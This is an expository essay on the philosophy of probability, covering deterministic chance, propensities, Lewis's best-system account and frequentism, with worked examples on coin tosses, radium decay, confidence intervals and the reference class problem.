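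Philosophers disagree about where the smooth spread comes from. Strevens bases it on the frequencies of actual starting conditions, and Gallow on the credences a reasonable person would have about them. Gallow's version makes the wheel's probability partly a matter of ignorance, but only slightly, since people with very different opinions about the croupier's speed should still arrive at a probability close to 50%.

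### Does the wheel have a chance of stopping on red?

Schaffer, in *Deterministic Chance?*, argues that in a deterministic world every chance is 0 or 1. His argument, as Glynn sets it out, relies on the connection between chance and reasonable belief. In a deterministic world, someone who knew the whole past and all the laws of nature could deduce where the wheel will stop. If chance is meant to guide even her beliefs, the chance of a particular result can't be 50%, because she should be certain whether it will happen. Schaffer adds that an event with a positive chance must be able to happen given the actual past and laws, and in a deterministic world only one result can.

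Glynn replies that chances are relative to a level of description. If two pea plants each carry one dominant and one recessive version of the genes for pea shape and pea colour, the laws of genetics give their offspring a 25% chance of having two matching copies of each gene. This can be correct even if the positions of all the particles determine which genes come together. Glynn concludes that the chance is 25% at the level of genes and 0 or 1 at the level of particles. The philosopher Carl Hoefer replies instead that a person who knows the past and the laws has information that bypasses the chance, so her certainty doesn't count against the chance being real.

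Lyon (2010), in *Deterministic probability*, agrees with Schaffer that a true chance should stay the same whatever else we learn about the past, and the wheel's 50% doesn't. But he denies that the 50% is a credence, and proposes a third kind of probability that is objective without being chance. Gallow gives a good reason not to treat such probabilities as mere opinion. A casino with a loaded die can't defend itself by pointing out that nobody knew. *Beyond Chance and Credence* (2018), UC Irvine's announcement of a talk by the philosopher Wayne Myrvold, makes the related point that we can sensibly ask whether a roulette wheel is fair even if physics is deterministic.

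Gallow and Lyon both accept that part of this dispute is about the word "chance". The wheel's equal bands are a physical fact that doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge, and they explain why red comes up half the time. A person who measures the starting speed of a particular spin can still predict the result with better than 50% accuracy. As far as anyone knows, radium has nothing comparable to measure.

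### Propensity

Settling that dispute would not settle what it means for a single event to have a chance. In the 1950s, Karl Popper proposed that a probability is a *propensity*, a tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. He was thinking partly of quantum experiments, in which changing the apparatus changes the probabilities. On his view, a die's tendency to land on six belongs jointly to the die, the table and the method of throwing, and it exists on each throw even if nobody throws the die again. Glynn notes that Popper thought such probabilities were incompatible with determinism.

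Later philosophers developed the idea in two directions. Donald Gillies defined a propensity as the tendency of *repeatable* conditions to produce certain frequencies in a long series. This definition makes propensities easy to test but gives no probability to a single event as such. James Fetzer and David Miller, like Popper in his later work, gave propensities to single events. On Miller's version, the propensity of an event tomorrow depends on the complete state of the world today. The lone unstable atom then has a chance of decaying, but no one can measure that chance by repeating the situation, because a complete state of the world never recurs.

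In the 1980s the philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a problem now named after him. His example used photons and a mirror, but an atom and a detector show the same problem. Suppose an atom has a 50% propensity to decay within an hour, and that the detector clicks for 20% of decays and never clicks otherwise. By the rules of probability, the chance of a decay without a click is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the chance of no click at all is 0.9. The probability that the atom decayed, given that there was no click, is therefore 0.4/0.9, or 44%. Given a click, it is 100%. These figures are sensible for a person listening to the detector, but they are very odd as propensities, because the atom's tendency to decay was 50% in either case and a later click can't change it. Humphreys concluded that propensities don't obey the ordinary rules of probability.

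One reply is to accept this and give propensities rules of their own, as Fetzer did. Another is that the propensities belong to the whole set-up at the start of the hour. The set-up has a 10% tendency to produce a decay with a click, a 40% tendency to produce a decay without one and a 50% tendency to produce neither. The 44% is just a ratio calculated from these figures, and we don't have to read it as a silent detector's tendency to have caused a decay. This reply keeps the usual rules of probability, but it means that some conditional probabilities don't measure a tendency of anything.

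A more basic complaint is that the word "propensity" names what needs explaining. The word alone doesn't explain why a strong tendency should make an outcome frequent, or why it should make a person confident that the outcome will occur.

### Lewis's best summary of the world

Lewis tried to explain chance without adding tendencies to the world. On his *best-system* account, which Glynn sets out, one compares systems for summarising everything that ever happens. A good system is simple, contains a lot of information and fits the facts well, meaning that it gives a high probability to what actually happened. These qualities have to be traded off against each other. A list of the time of every radium decay would be very informative but far too long, while a rule that gives every radium atom the same 0.043% chance of decaying each year is short and fits the decays well. The laws of nature are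 the regularities in the system that best balances these qualities, and the chances are the probabilities that follow from those laws.

This account can also assign a chance of decay to the lone atom. A general rule relating the structure of nuclei to their decay rates would cover that atom, and the system would include the rule because it summarises the behaviour of all the other nuclei. The atom's chance of decay need not match its own frequency of decay.

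Critics find it strange that an atom's chance of decaying today should depend on what happens to other atoms, including future ones. The account also needs a standard of simplicity, and if that standard is ours, chances depend on us more than Lewis wanted. *Lewis on chance*, a set of seminar notes, raises a further worry about how to measure fit in a world with infinitely many events.

Lewis denied that a deterministic world could have chances between 0 and 1. Briggs, in *Why Lewisians Should Love Deterministic Chance*, argues that Lewis's general approach allows them, and Glynn makes a similar case. A system with only the laws of particles contains little usable information about peas or gases, so adding the laws of genetics might improve it even if particles behave deterministically. If so, the best-system account could in principle assign chances to events in economics or politics.

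### When would a political outcome have a chance?

A chance can change until the matter is settled, as the walker's did in the labyrinth. But the chance now must equal the average of the chances the event might have at a given later time, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose the walker has a 42% chance of reaching the centre, and in half an hour that chance is equally likely to be 26% or one other value. The other value must be 58%.

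Some political outcomes have whatever kind of chance a coin flip has, because a coin flip decides them. According to Bartoš and colleagues, coin flips broke ties in local elections in the Philippines in 2004 and 2013. In an ordinary election, by contrast, a forecaster might give a candidate 60% on the eve of the vote because the polls are close. If nearly all the voters have made up their minds, the actual chance could already be 99% or 1%. A forecaster who is 60% confident that it is 99% and 40% confident that it is 1% would still give the candidate about 60%, so the forecast can be reasonable even if the forecaster doesn't believe the chance is anywhere near 60%.

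Chance events have more time to affect an election 20 years away. If a collapse theory is true, random events in molecules can cause mutations, and tiny disturbances in the air can grow into different weather. Over two decades, these could plausibly affect who is alive to stand and what voters are worried about. The result would then probably have a chance between 0 and 1 today, but calculating it would require knowing the present state of the world in impossible detail.

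If the world is deterministic, the election could have such a chance only at a higher level, like the wheel or the peas. The wheel's 50% stays the same under almost any change in how the croupier spins, whereas a small, lasting shift in prices or party loyalty can change who is likely to win an election. A past frequency isn't enough to establish a chance either. Strevens imagines a country that has 200 presidents in 800 years, 20 of them named James. If the country had held more elections, there would be no reason to expect 10% of the additional presidents to be named James, so the 10% is an accident and not a chance. For a political outcome to have a chance, a regularity would have to hold, for some good reason, in elections that haven't been held yet.

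The same conditions apply to technology. The decay of a single radioactive atom in a chip's casing can corrupt the chip's memory, so the chance of a computer crash can come from the chance of that decay. Whether AI causes human extinction before 2100 depends on a vast number of events, including decisions that people have not yet made. If a collapse theory is true, extinction by this route probably has some chance now, which companies and governments may raise or lower. A forecaster's 10% could be a reasonable credence even if that chance is 1% or 40%. If the world is deterministic and no law-like regularity covers the case, the chance is already 0 or 1, and the 10% can only be a credence.

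## Probability as frequency in repeated trials

*Frequentism* is the view that a probability is a relative frequency in an actual or imagined series of trials. Counts of radium decays are steady, so perhaps "probability" is just a name for such frequencies, and we need neither propensities nor Lewis's best summary of the world to explain it. On the simplest version, to say that a radium atom has a 50% probability of decaying within 1,600 years means that half of all radium atoms decay in that time, and there is no further fact about how strongly any one atom tends to decay.

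### Why frequentism appealed to scientists

Counts don't depend on opinion, so two people with different beliefs about atoms will find the same number of marks on Rutherford and Geiger's tape. Frequentism therefore seems to easily meet Salmon's requirement for a method of finding out what the probabilities are.

Defining probability as frequency also turns Kolmogorov's rules into facts about counting. Suppose 600 rolls of a die include 110 fives and 90 sixes. The share of sixes can't be negative, and the share of rolls that land on some face is 600/600, or 1. The share that land on five or six is 200/600, which is 110/600 plus 90/600. The formula for conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, also follows from counting. If 290 of the rolls were even, the share of sixes among the even rolls is 90/290, which equals 90/600 divided by 290/600.

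Steeger (2022), in *Hypothetical Frequencies as Approximations*, considers this explanation of the rules the core of what frequentism offers. As Steeger presents it, a frequentist in the scientific tradition wants an account of the probabilities in physics and similar sciences, not of the weight of evidence in a courtroom or a person's confidence that it will rain tomorrow.

### Actual series and imagined ones

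According to *finite frequentism*, the probability of an outcome is its share of the actual trials, however many there are. Philosophers usually trace this view to the logician John Venn, who wrote in 1866 that "probability is nothing but that proportion". The University of Washington's *Finite Frequency Theories of Probability* (2013), a set of lecture slides, notes that people use this label for several theories. One difference is whether the proportion is one that somebody has measured or one that exists whether or not anybody counts.

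According to *hypothetical frequentism*, which philosophers associate with Hans Reichenbach, the probability of an outcome is the limit that its share of the trials would approach if the trials went on forever. The share of heads has the limit 1/2 if, for any margin, however small, the share eventually comes within that margin of 1/2 and stays there.

The applied mathematician Richard von Mises worked out the most precise theory of this kind in 1919. He said that probabilities exist only relative to a *collective*, an endless sequence of outcomes that satisfies two axioms:

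- **Convergence:** the share of each outcome has a limit.
- **Randomness:** the limit stays the same if you keep only some of the trials, as long as you pick them by a rule that doesn't use their own results. "Every second toss" and "every toss that follows three heads" are both acceptable rules.

The randomness axiom expresses the experience of gamblers, who have never found a system for choosing when to bet that beats a fair coin.

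| Sequence | Convergence | Randomness |
|---|---|---|
| HT HHTT HHHHTTTT ... (each run twice as long as in the previous group) | Fails: the share of heads keeps moving between about 1/2 and 2/3 | Does not arise |
| HTHTHTHT ... | Holds: the limit is 1/2 | Fails: the odd-numbered tosses are all heads |
| H HT HH HTT HTH HHT HHH ... (the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary, with H for 1 and T for 0) | Holds: the limit is 1/2 | Holds for simple rules such as "every second toss", but fails for anyone who has worked out the recipe |

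The binary sequence shows why von Mises had difficulty deciding which rules to allow. Abraham Wald proved in the 1930s that collectives exist for any list of rules that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Alonzo Church then proposed allowing exactly the rules that a computer could follow, which excludes the binary sequence. But Jean Ville had already found a flaw in all such lists. Each allows collectives for a fair coin in which, after some point, the share of heads approaches 1/2 only from above. A gambler who bet on heads every time would eventually be ahead and could leave with a profit.

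In the 1960s Per Martin-Löf found a much more successful definition of a random sequence. But his definition takes Kolmogorov's probabilities for granted, so it can't also be used to explain what a probability is. Steeger responds by giving up the randomness axiom and keeping convergence. Heads then has a probability of 50% in the sequence HTHTHT..., and frequentists no longer claim to explain why nobody can reliably win by betting on coin tosses.

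EBSCO's *Mises Develops the Frequency Theory of Probability* mentions the objection that no finite sample can confirm or refute a statement about a limit. A coin could land tails a million times in a row and still have a limiting share of heads of 1/2, because the first million tosses don't affect the limit of an endless series.

### The law of large numbers

The share of heads in real coin tosses becomes nearly stable after a finite number of tosses, and a theorem that Jacob Bernoulli published in 1713 seems to explain why. The theorem, known as the *law of large numbers*, applies when trials are independent and an outcome has the same chance p in each. As the number of trials grows, the probability that the outcome's share differs from p by more than a given margin approaches 0, however small the margin.

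The reason is that the standard deviation of the share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of trials, and this shrinks as n grows. A general inequality then limits how often the share can be far from p:

P(share differs from p by ε or more) ≤ p(1 − p) / (nε²)

For a fair coin and a margin ε of one percentage point, the right-hand side is 25% after 10,000 tosses and 0.25% after a million. These limits are very cautious because the inequality has to hold for every kind of trial, so a direct calculation for coins is more informative.

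| Fair tosses | Standard deviation | Range that contains the number of heads about 96% of the time | The same range as a share | Probability of exactly half heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 40 to 60 | 40% to 60% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 4,900 to 5,100 | 49% to 51% | 0.8% |

As with the radium atoms, the likely range for the number of heads widens as the tosses continue, but it narrows as a share of all tosses. An exactly even split becomes less likely, so the law of large numbers doesn't mean that the numbers of heads and tails even out. A surplus of 60 heads over tails would be astonishing after 100 tosses but is unremarkable after 10,000.

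The law of large numbers does not prove that probability is long-run frequency, because it already uses probability in three places. It assumes that each toss has a chance p of landing heads, and that the tosses are independent, which means that their probabilities multiply. It then concludes only that the share of heads will *probably* be close to p.

A frequentist might try to translate the "probably" in the law of large numbers into frequencies. "The share of heads in 10,000 tosses will be between 49% and 51% with a probability of 96%" becomes "in a long series of such sets of 10,000 tosses, about 96% of the sets will have a share in that range." But a long series of sets could also turn out untypically. The law implies only that this is improbable, so the frequentist has to translate that improbability too, and each further translation leaves another to translate. The stronger version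 of the law, for endless series, also relies on probability, since it implies only that the share converges to the probability of heads, p, *with probability 1*.

Steeger accepts that this would be a vicious circle if frequentists used the law to define probability. On a more modest reading, the law shows that frequentism is self-consistent, because the theory doesn't predict that frequencies will depart from the probabilities. The law also makes frequencies good *evidence* for a chance, on any view of what chance is. In the 350,757 filmed coin flips, 50.77% landed on the starting side. If the true chance had been 50%, the standard deviation would have been about 0.08 percentage points, so the result was about nine standard deviations above 50%, which is overwhelming evidence against that chance. With only 10,000 flips, the same share would have been ordinary for a 50% chance.

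### A coin tossed an odd number of times

The philosopher Alan Hájek, the best-known critic of frequentism, made fifteen arguments against finite frequentism in *“Mises redux” — Redux* (1996) and published fifteen more against hypothetical frequentism in 2009. In *Defending infinitary frequentism from some arguments*, Pruss (2012) regards fourteen of the later fifteen as strong against the standard form of hypothetical frequentism, though he wants to defend a frequentism of infinite series.

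Whether a coin is fair surely doesn't depend on whether people toss it an odd or an even number of times, but the finite version implies that it does. Suppose people toss a coin 1,001 times and then lose it. If probability is the actual share of heads, the coin wasn't fair, because heads can't make up exactly half of an odd number of tosses. An even number hardly helps, since a symmetrical coin tossed 10,000 times has less than a 1% chance of landing heads exactly half the time.

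Pruss raises a related problem about physics. In a finite number of trials, an outcome's frequency is always one whole number divided by another, but quantum theory also produces irrational probabilities, which no such fraction can equal. For example, a radium atom's chance of surviving for its average lifetime of about 2,300 years is 1/e (roughly 36.8%), which is irrational.

Moving to an endless series solves both problems, because a limit can be exactly 1/2 or 1/e. Steeger solves them using only the actual tosses, by treating a probability as an approximate description. Calling a coin fair then means claiming that the share of heads differs from 1/2 by no more than a stated tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, 501 heads in 1,001 tosses is well within the limit. However, 0.5001 describes those tosses as well as 0.5 does. Steeger chooses one number by convention, guided by facts such as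 the coin's symmetry, and admits that the choice of tolerance is partly subjective.

### Does an atom's chance depend on distant atoms?

Another of Hájek's objections concerns radium itself, and one can set it out as follows:

1. If finite frequentism is true, this atom's chance of decaying within a year is the share of all radium atoms that decay within a year.
2. That share would have been different if many atoms in distant galaxies had decayed sooner.
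3. What those distant atoms do makes no difference to this atom's chance of decaying.
4. So this atom's chance isn't that share, and finite frequentism is false.

A frequentist can reject the third premise by saying that a probability belongs to a whole class of atoms. Decays elsewhere then change the probability without affecting this atom, just as a runner can drop from third place to fourth because someone else speeds up. Steeger's tolerance also helps, since the description "0.043% a year" would still hold after a good many early decays.

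In quantum theory, physicists calculate radium's decay rate from the nucleus and the barrier around the alpha particle, without reference to other galaxies. They count other radium atoms because the atoms are alike, which makes the counts evidence about this one. They don't treat the decay constant like a runner's place in a race, which depends on the other runners, though that comparison would be right if probability were a kind of census. The objection therefore seems to me to succeed against finite frequentism, unless one is willing to say that a single atom has no chance of its own. It doesn't apply to hypothetical frequentism, which replaces the actual distant atoms with an imagined series.

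### A series that never happens

That imagined series is where hypothetical frequentism gets into trouble:

1. If hypothetical frequentism is true, a coin's probability of heads is the limit that the share of heads would have if someone tossed it forever.
2. Nobody will toss it forever, so there must be a fact about what would have happened.
3. If each toss is a matter of chance, many different endless series could have happened, and nothing settles which of them would have.
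4. Some of those series have the wrong limit or no limit at all.
5. So there is no settled limit for the probability to be.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey compared asking how an imaginary toss would have landed with asking for the mass of a planet that doesn't exist. A fair coin could land heads forever, or produce the groups HT, HHTT, HHHHTTTT in the table. Every particular endless series of fair tosses has probability 0, whether it looks contrived or well mixed.

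The usual reply is that the series with the wrong limit have a total probability of 0, so we can ignore them. This is the strong law of large numbers again. It is correct as mathematics, but a definition of probability can't use "probability 0".

In 2021 Mario Hubert proposed *typicality frequentism* as a way to avoid this circularity. He starts from a physical theory and adds a measure of how large different sets of physical states are. The probability of an outcome is the limit that its share of the trials typically approaches, where "typically" means in nearly all states, as judged by that measure. Something similar works well for the roulette wheel, where nearly any smooth spread of speeds leads to about half black and half red. But Hubert has to stipulate the measure, and a critic can ask why a set of states that is small by that measure can be ignored. If the answer is that such states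 are improbable, the definition is circular again.

Another problem is that the limiting frequency depends on the order of the trials. In the sequence HTHTHT..., the limiting frequency of heads is 1/2, but if the same tosses are rearranged as HHT HHT HHT..., it is 2/3. Both sequences contain infinitely many heads and tails, so every toss in the first has a place in the second. Coin tosses have a natural order in time, but atoms spread across a universe don't obviously have one, and their chance of decay shouldn't depend on the order in which somebody lists them.

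### Limits as approximations

Steeger thinks these arguments show how not to use a limit. The philosopher John Norton distinguishes an approximation, which is an inexact description of a real thing, from an idealisation, which is a separate and perhaps fictional thing that resembles the real one. For example, the ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume is 3/r, where r is the radius. As r grows, the ratio approaches 0, so "about 0" is a good description of very large spheres, even though there is no infinite sphere with a ratio of exactly 0.

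In another of Norton's examples, the infinite object can be defined mathematically but has the wrong properties. As a ball of radius 1 is stretched into a longer and longer cigar shape, its ratio of surface to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36, so that figure is right for any cigar that is long enough. Stretched without end, the cigar becomes an infinite cylinder. But a long cylinder of radius 1 has a ratio close to 2, so someone who used the infinite cylinder to study long cigars could easily get the wrong answer.

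Steeger treats frequencies the same way. We are describing the real, finite set of tosses. The endless sequence is only a precise way to specify a number that fits them, and any sequence with a suitable limit will do. It no longer matters how an imaginary toss would have landed, or that reordering an endless sequence can change its limit, because the share of heads in a finite set is the same in any order.

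Mathematicians often add a fourth rule to Kolmogorov's three, extending the addition of probabilities to infinite lists of outcomes. One of Hájek's more technical objections is that limiting frequencies can break this rule. If a machine stamps each ticket with the next whole number, every number appears once and so has a limiting share of 0. These shares add up to 0, but the share of tickets with some number on them is 1. Steeger replies that the rule is a smoothness assumption, which scientists can adopt where it suits the system they are describing, and that Kolmogorov presented it as optional.

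I find this the most defensible form of frequentism, mainly because Steeger claims so little for it. It shows why steady frequencies obey the rules of probability, but not that the frequencies had to be steady.

### What explains the steady frequencies?

Hájek's complaint about explanation concerns exactly this gap. He thinks frequentists have the order of explanation backwards:

1. Each radium atom's chance of decaying explains why the share that decays is so steady from year to year.
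2. Nothing explains itself.
3. If finite frequentism is true, the chance is that share.
4. So finite frequentism is false.

Hypothetical frequentists can deny the third premise because they define the chance of an outcome as its share of the results in an endless series of trials. But a series that never happens doesn't explain anything about an actual series.

A frequentist's best reply is to deny the first premise and say that physics explains the frequencies. The equal bands on a roulette wheel and the spread of the croupier's speeds explain why red comes up half the time, and the word "chance" adds nothing to that explanation. Steeger takes roughly this view, leaving other theories to explain why the data are steady, and suggests that anyone who wants a causal explanation could add underlying propensities.

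With radium the reply is weaker. Physics explains why all radium nuclei have the same barrier, but what quantum theory derives from the barrier is a probability of escape. If a collapse theory is true, the explanation of the steady counts has to mention that probability, and a frequentist who reads it as another name for the counts has explained nothing. (The propensity view has a similar gap.)

A related objection is that trials may differ from one another. Someone who practises darts might hit the bullseye with 5% of her early throws and 30% of her later ones. Her overall share of hits falls somewhere in between, and may not be the right probability for any throw. Steeger suggests imagining a series of throws in which her skill stays fixed as it was at a particular moment. Hájek answers that this brings in propensities indirectly and makes the frequencies unnecessary. He has a point, because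 the imagined series is useful only if her tendency to hit the bullseye is the same on every throw. Steeger maintains that the frequencies are still useful for explaining why such probabilities obey Kolmogorov's rules.

### Frequentist statistics without the philosophy

"Frequentist" is also the name of a school of statistics, and a person can use its methods without holding any view of what probability is. Frequentist statisticians judge a method by how often it would lead to mistakes. Suppose an inspector calls a coin biased if 100 tosses produce fewer than 40 or more than 60 heads. She will wrongly call about 3.5% of fair coins biased. She will also pass about 54% of coins whose true chance of heads is 60%, so she needs more tosses to catch them.

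Both error rates follow from the chances of the tosses and the rules of probability. They are the same whether those chances are propensities, parts of Lewis's best summary or limits of frequencies. Physicists who disagree about quantum theory can therefore agree on the error bars for a half-life. Steeger accepts scientists' use of credences alongside a frequentist account of chance.

### What a 95% confidence interval means

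A *confidence interval* is a range that a statistician calculates from data by a method with a known success rate. For a share f in a large number n of independent trials, the usual 95% interval runs from

f − 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n) to f + 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n)

The reasoning behind it reverses the calculation for coins. In about 95% of long series, the share of heads falls within 1.96 standard deviations of the true chance. Whenever the share is that close to the chance, the chance is equally close to the share, so an interval of that width around the share will contain it. (The formula uses f to estimate the standard deviation, since nobody knows the true chance.)

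Suppose 100 tosses of a coin produce 60 heads. The 95% confidence interval for the coin's chance of heads runs from 50.4% to 69.6%. The 95% means that if people kept tossing coins and calculating intervals in this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true chance of heads. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that this coin's chance is between 50.4% and 69.6%. The coin's chance is a fixed number that either is in that range or isn't, so a strict frequentist assigns no probability other than 0 or 1 to its being there.

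Someone who uses credences can assign a probability to this interval containing the coin's true chance of heads, but that probability need not be 95%. If the coin came from ordinary pocket change, it is far more likely to be a normal coin that happened to land heads 60 times than one that favours heads by several percentage points. In that case, this interval is probably one of the 5% that miss the true value.

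A method can be right 75% of the time even though 75% is the wrong level of confidence to have in any of its results. Suppose a faulty thermometer always reads one degree too high or one degree too low, with equal chance each time, and you take two readings. If they differ, you report the temperature midway between them, which is certain to be right. If they agree, you report one degree below the reading, which is right half the time. The readings differ half the time, so the method is right 75% of the time overall. But if your readings are 20 and 22 degrees, you know that the temperature is 21, and it would be absurd to be only 75% confident. If both readings are 20, you report 19, and without other information you should be only 50% confident in it.

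If an experiment with a large sample is repeated at the same sample size, the second share has, on average, about an 83% chance of falling inside the first experiment's 95% confidence interval. People often assume the chance is 95%, but it is lower because the second share varies as well as the first.

For their coin flips, Bartoš and colleagues reported *credible* intervals, which do express a 95% credence. A confidence interval for the share of flips that landed on the starting side covers the same range. The two kinds of interval mean different things, but they agree here because, with so many flips, a person's earlier opinion about coins hardly affects the result.

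The long-run success rate of confidence intervals can apply to a series of different experiments as well as to repetitions of the same one. If a laboratory calculated 95% confidence intervals for a half-life, a coin's bias, the strength of a cable and so on, about 95% of them would contain the true value over the years, provided the assumptions behind each interval were true. At least one of the teams that measured radium's half-life probably underestimated its error, in which case its real success rate was lower than the one it claimed.

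## How the frequency reading handles events that happen once

A success rate for a long run of different experiments is of little help to someone who wants a probability for a single event. According to some frequentists, there is no such probability to be had. Their argument is short:

1. A probability is the relative frequency of an outcome in a series of trials.
2. A one-off event belongs to no series of trials.
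3. So a one-off event has no probability.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so anyone who thinks that one-off events can have probabilities must reject at least one premise.

### Napoleon and the man of forty

In his 1940 address *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, von Mises refused to apply the mathematics of probability to the question of whether Napoleon was a real person or a solar myth, because that question doesn't belong to a sequence of uniform, repeated observations. He didn't object to people using the word "probable" about Napoleon in conversation. He pointed out that people also use "energy" in ways that have nothing to do with physics, and that this doesn't make the physicist's definition less valuable.

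Von Mises took the same view of people who do belong to a series. An insurer can calculate from its records what share of healthy 40-year-old men die within a year. For von Mises, that share is a property of the group, and the phrase "probability of death", when applied to one man, "has no meaning at all for us". Similarly, the households in a town can average 1.8 children although no household has 1.8 children.

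Von Mises therefore didn't need the second premise. On his view, the insured man has no probability of his own even though he belongs to a well-documented series, and the same is true of a single radium atom.

### Reichenbach's borrowed meaning

Reichenbach, in *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, agreed that a single throw of a die strictly speaking has no probability. But people have to act on single events, so he gave statements about their probability a "fictitious" meaning, derived from the series each event belongs to. If five throws in six land on something other than 1, someone who has to guess the next throw should guess "not 1", because always guessing this way will be right five times in six. Reichenbach called the guess a *posit*, a statement treated as true without knowing whether it is, and he called the 5/6 its *weight*.

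In "Probability and Induction", a chapter of his 1938 book *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach applied the frequency reading to a friend who may or may not arrive by train. Suppose the weight of "he will arrive" is one third. Over 300 such evenings, always going to the station would mean 200 wasted trips, and always staying home would strand the friend 100 times. Going is the better choice if stranding him is more than twice as bad as a wasted trip. If the weight were one hundredth, stranding him would have to be more than 99 times as bad.

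Reichenbach handled decisions that never recur by widening the series to include all of a person's actions, from posting a letter or waiting for a tram to making a major choice. Someone who always acts on the more likely outcome will be right more often over this long series.

A good overall record doesn't show that each weight was right. Suppose half of someone's predictions are about events that happen 90% of the time, and half are about events that happen 50% of the time. About 70% of the events will happen, which is also what she would expect if she had swapped the two weights. To get the individual weights right, she needs a frequency for each kind of event, and a one-off event doesn't provide one. A high long-run success rate is also little reassurance when one failure can end the run. A gambler who stakes everything he owns on each of 20 bets, with a 90% chance of winning each time,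 has only a 12% chance of winning them all.

Reichenbach had a reason for not simply allowing single-case probabilities, which was that nobody could verify one. If a throw doesn't land on 1, that is compatible with a probability of 5/6 for "not 1", but also with 3/4 or even 1/6. This is a good objection only if a statement must be verifiable to have a meaning, a doctrine that was popular among philosophers of science in the 1930s and has few defenders now. (One throw does provide a little evidence. "Not 1" is five times as likely if its probability is 5/6 as it would be if its probability were 1/6.)

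### The only atom of its kind

Suppose a certain kind of nucleus forms only once in the history of the universe, and quantum theory implies that it has a half-life of one hour, and so a 50% chance of decaying within an hour. Since the frequency of decay within that hour can only be 0 or 1, finite frequentism implies that the 50% figure is wrong whether or not the nucleus decays.

That is hard to believe, because the same theory works for radium, and the calculation doesn't depend on how many nuclei of a given kind exist. Physicists also calculate half-lives for nuclei that no one has yet made. Their results for very heavy nuclei can be wrong by a large factor, but nobody thinks this is because the nuclei are scarce.

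A frequentist could appeal to an imaginary endless series of such atoms, but nothing settles how that series would have gone. A more promising reply is to put the lone atom in a larger class. If we watch one atom of every unstable kind, each for its own half-life, about half of them will decay. The lone atom belongs to that class, so we can assign it the class's frequency of about 50%. But to decide how long to watch the lone atom, we must already know its half-life, which came from theory. The half-life can't consist in this frequency, because we need the half-life to define the frequency.

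The example works even if Bohmian mechanics is true and the moment of decay is fixed in advance. The 50% would then come from the spread of the particles' possible starting positions, which still isn't a count of decays. So the first premise is false, unless we follow von Mises and deny that any single atom has a probability.

### How unique is a one-off event?

The second premise fails for a different reason. Fetzer (1977), in *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'*, describes trying to start his car on 12 March 1976. The car, a red 1970 Audi with 88,358.4 miles on it, was in the right-hand section of a wooden garage in Lexington. The morning was misty, and he had drunk a cup of coffee half an hour earlier. The car didn't start. No other attempt to start a car fits this description, and he could have kept adding to it indefinitely.

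A coin toss at ten o'clock also differs in countless ways from one at eleven. If an event belonged to no series because its full details were unique, no coin toss or radium decay would belong to one either, and the frequency reading would apply to nothing. If a looser description is enough, Fetzer's attempt belongs with other attempts to start old cars in damp weather. Reichenbach treated historical claims this way. The claim that Napoleon was ill at the battle of Leipzig comes from a certain type of chronicle, and historians could count how often statements in such chronicles turn out to be correct.

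The second premise is therefore true only of closely similar trials, and similarity is a matter of degree.

### Which class does John Smith belong to?

If looser descriptions are allowed, each event belongs to many series at once. Venn discussed this in the nineteenth century with the example of John Smith, a man of 50 who wants to know whether he will live to 61. The figures here are invented:

| Class of people aged 50 | Share who live to 61 |
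|---|---|
| Englishmen | 85% |
| Englishmen who have never smoked | 90% |
| People with tuberculosis | 40% |

John Smith belongs to all three classes, so the frequencies alone don't give him a single probability. This is the *reference class problem*. A reference class is the set of cases among which we count an event to give it a probability.

Reichenbach's answer was to use the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics, because narrowing the class can improve predictions. Suppose an outcome happens in 50% of cases, so that someone who always bets on it wins half the time. Now suppose those cases divide into two equal groups, and the outcome happens in 25% of one and 75% of the other. Someone who can tell the groups apart will bet against the outcome in the first group and on it in the second, and will win 75% of the time. Reichenbach said that a careful doctor narrows the class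 by taking an X-ray. We can ignore classes that make no difference to the frequency, such as people with the patient's initials.

But his rule need not pick out one class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, discusses an Englishman with tuberculosis in Madeira. Suppose the island's doctors have records for 1,000 English visitors, of whom 100 improved during their stay, and for 1,000 visitors with tuberculosis, of whom 900 improved. Fifty people appear in both sets of records, but nobody counted how many of those 50 improved. The Englishman's probability of improving is 10% if he is classed with the English visitors and 90% if he is classed with the visitors who have tuberculosis. Neither class is narrower, because neither contains the other.

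For overlapping classes, Reichenbach recommended the class of people who belong to both. That is sensible advice, but the records say nothing about how its members fared. The two totals are compatible with every one of the 50 having benefited, and with none of them having done so:

| | If all 50 benefited | If none of the 50 benefited |
|---|---|---|
| English visitors who benefited | 50 + 50 others = 100 | 0 + 100 others = 100 |
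| Visitors with tuberculosis who benefited | 50 + 850 others = 900 | 0 + 900 others = 900 |

Suppose the doctors then trace four of the 50 and find that three benefited. They now have a frequency of 75% for the narrowest class, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. Whether this counts as "reliable statistics" depends on how much precision someone is willing to give up for a closer match. Reichenbach acknowledged this trade-off, but his rule doesn't determine how much precision to give up.

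It is also hard to know which facts about a person matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* suggests that the right class depends on all the relevant evidence, but that we can't tell which evidence is relevant without already using probabilities. In Fetzer's car example, damp in the distributor probably mattered and his flannel shirt probably didn't, but if each attempt to start the car is the only member of its fully described class, we can't learn this from frequencies. Fetzer concluded that we need propensities, which depend on the causes at work. Propensities explain why the shirt is irrelevant, but a mechanic would still have to compare similar attempts to check.

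### Would Greece leave the euro?

Choosing a reference class is even harder for political events. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, on the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left it, so the event looked unique. Tetlock said that a forecaster could count it among failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced currency conversions, each class narrower than the last.

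These classes don't nest as neatly as Tetlock's wording suggests, since a government can replace its currency without withdrawing from any agreement. A list of forced conversions also doesn't provide a frequency, because it contains only cases where conversion happened. The forecaster has to add countries that nearly converted but didn't, and decide which came close enough to include. Greece kept the euro that year, but this doesn't show which class was best, since it is compatible with a probability of either 5% or 60%.

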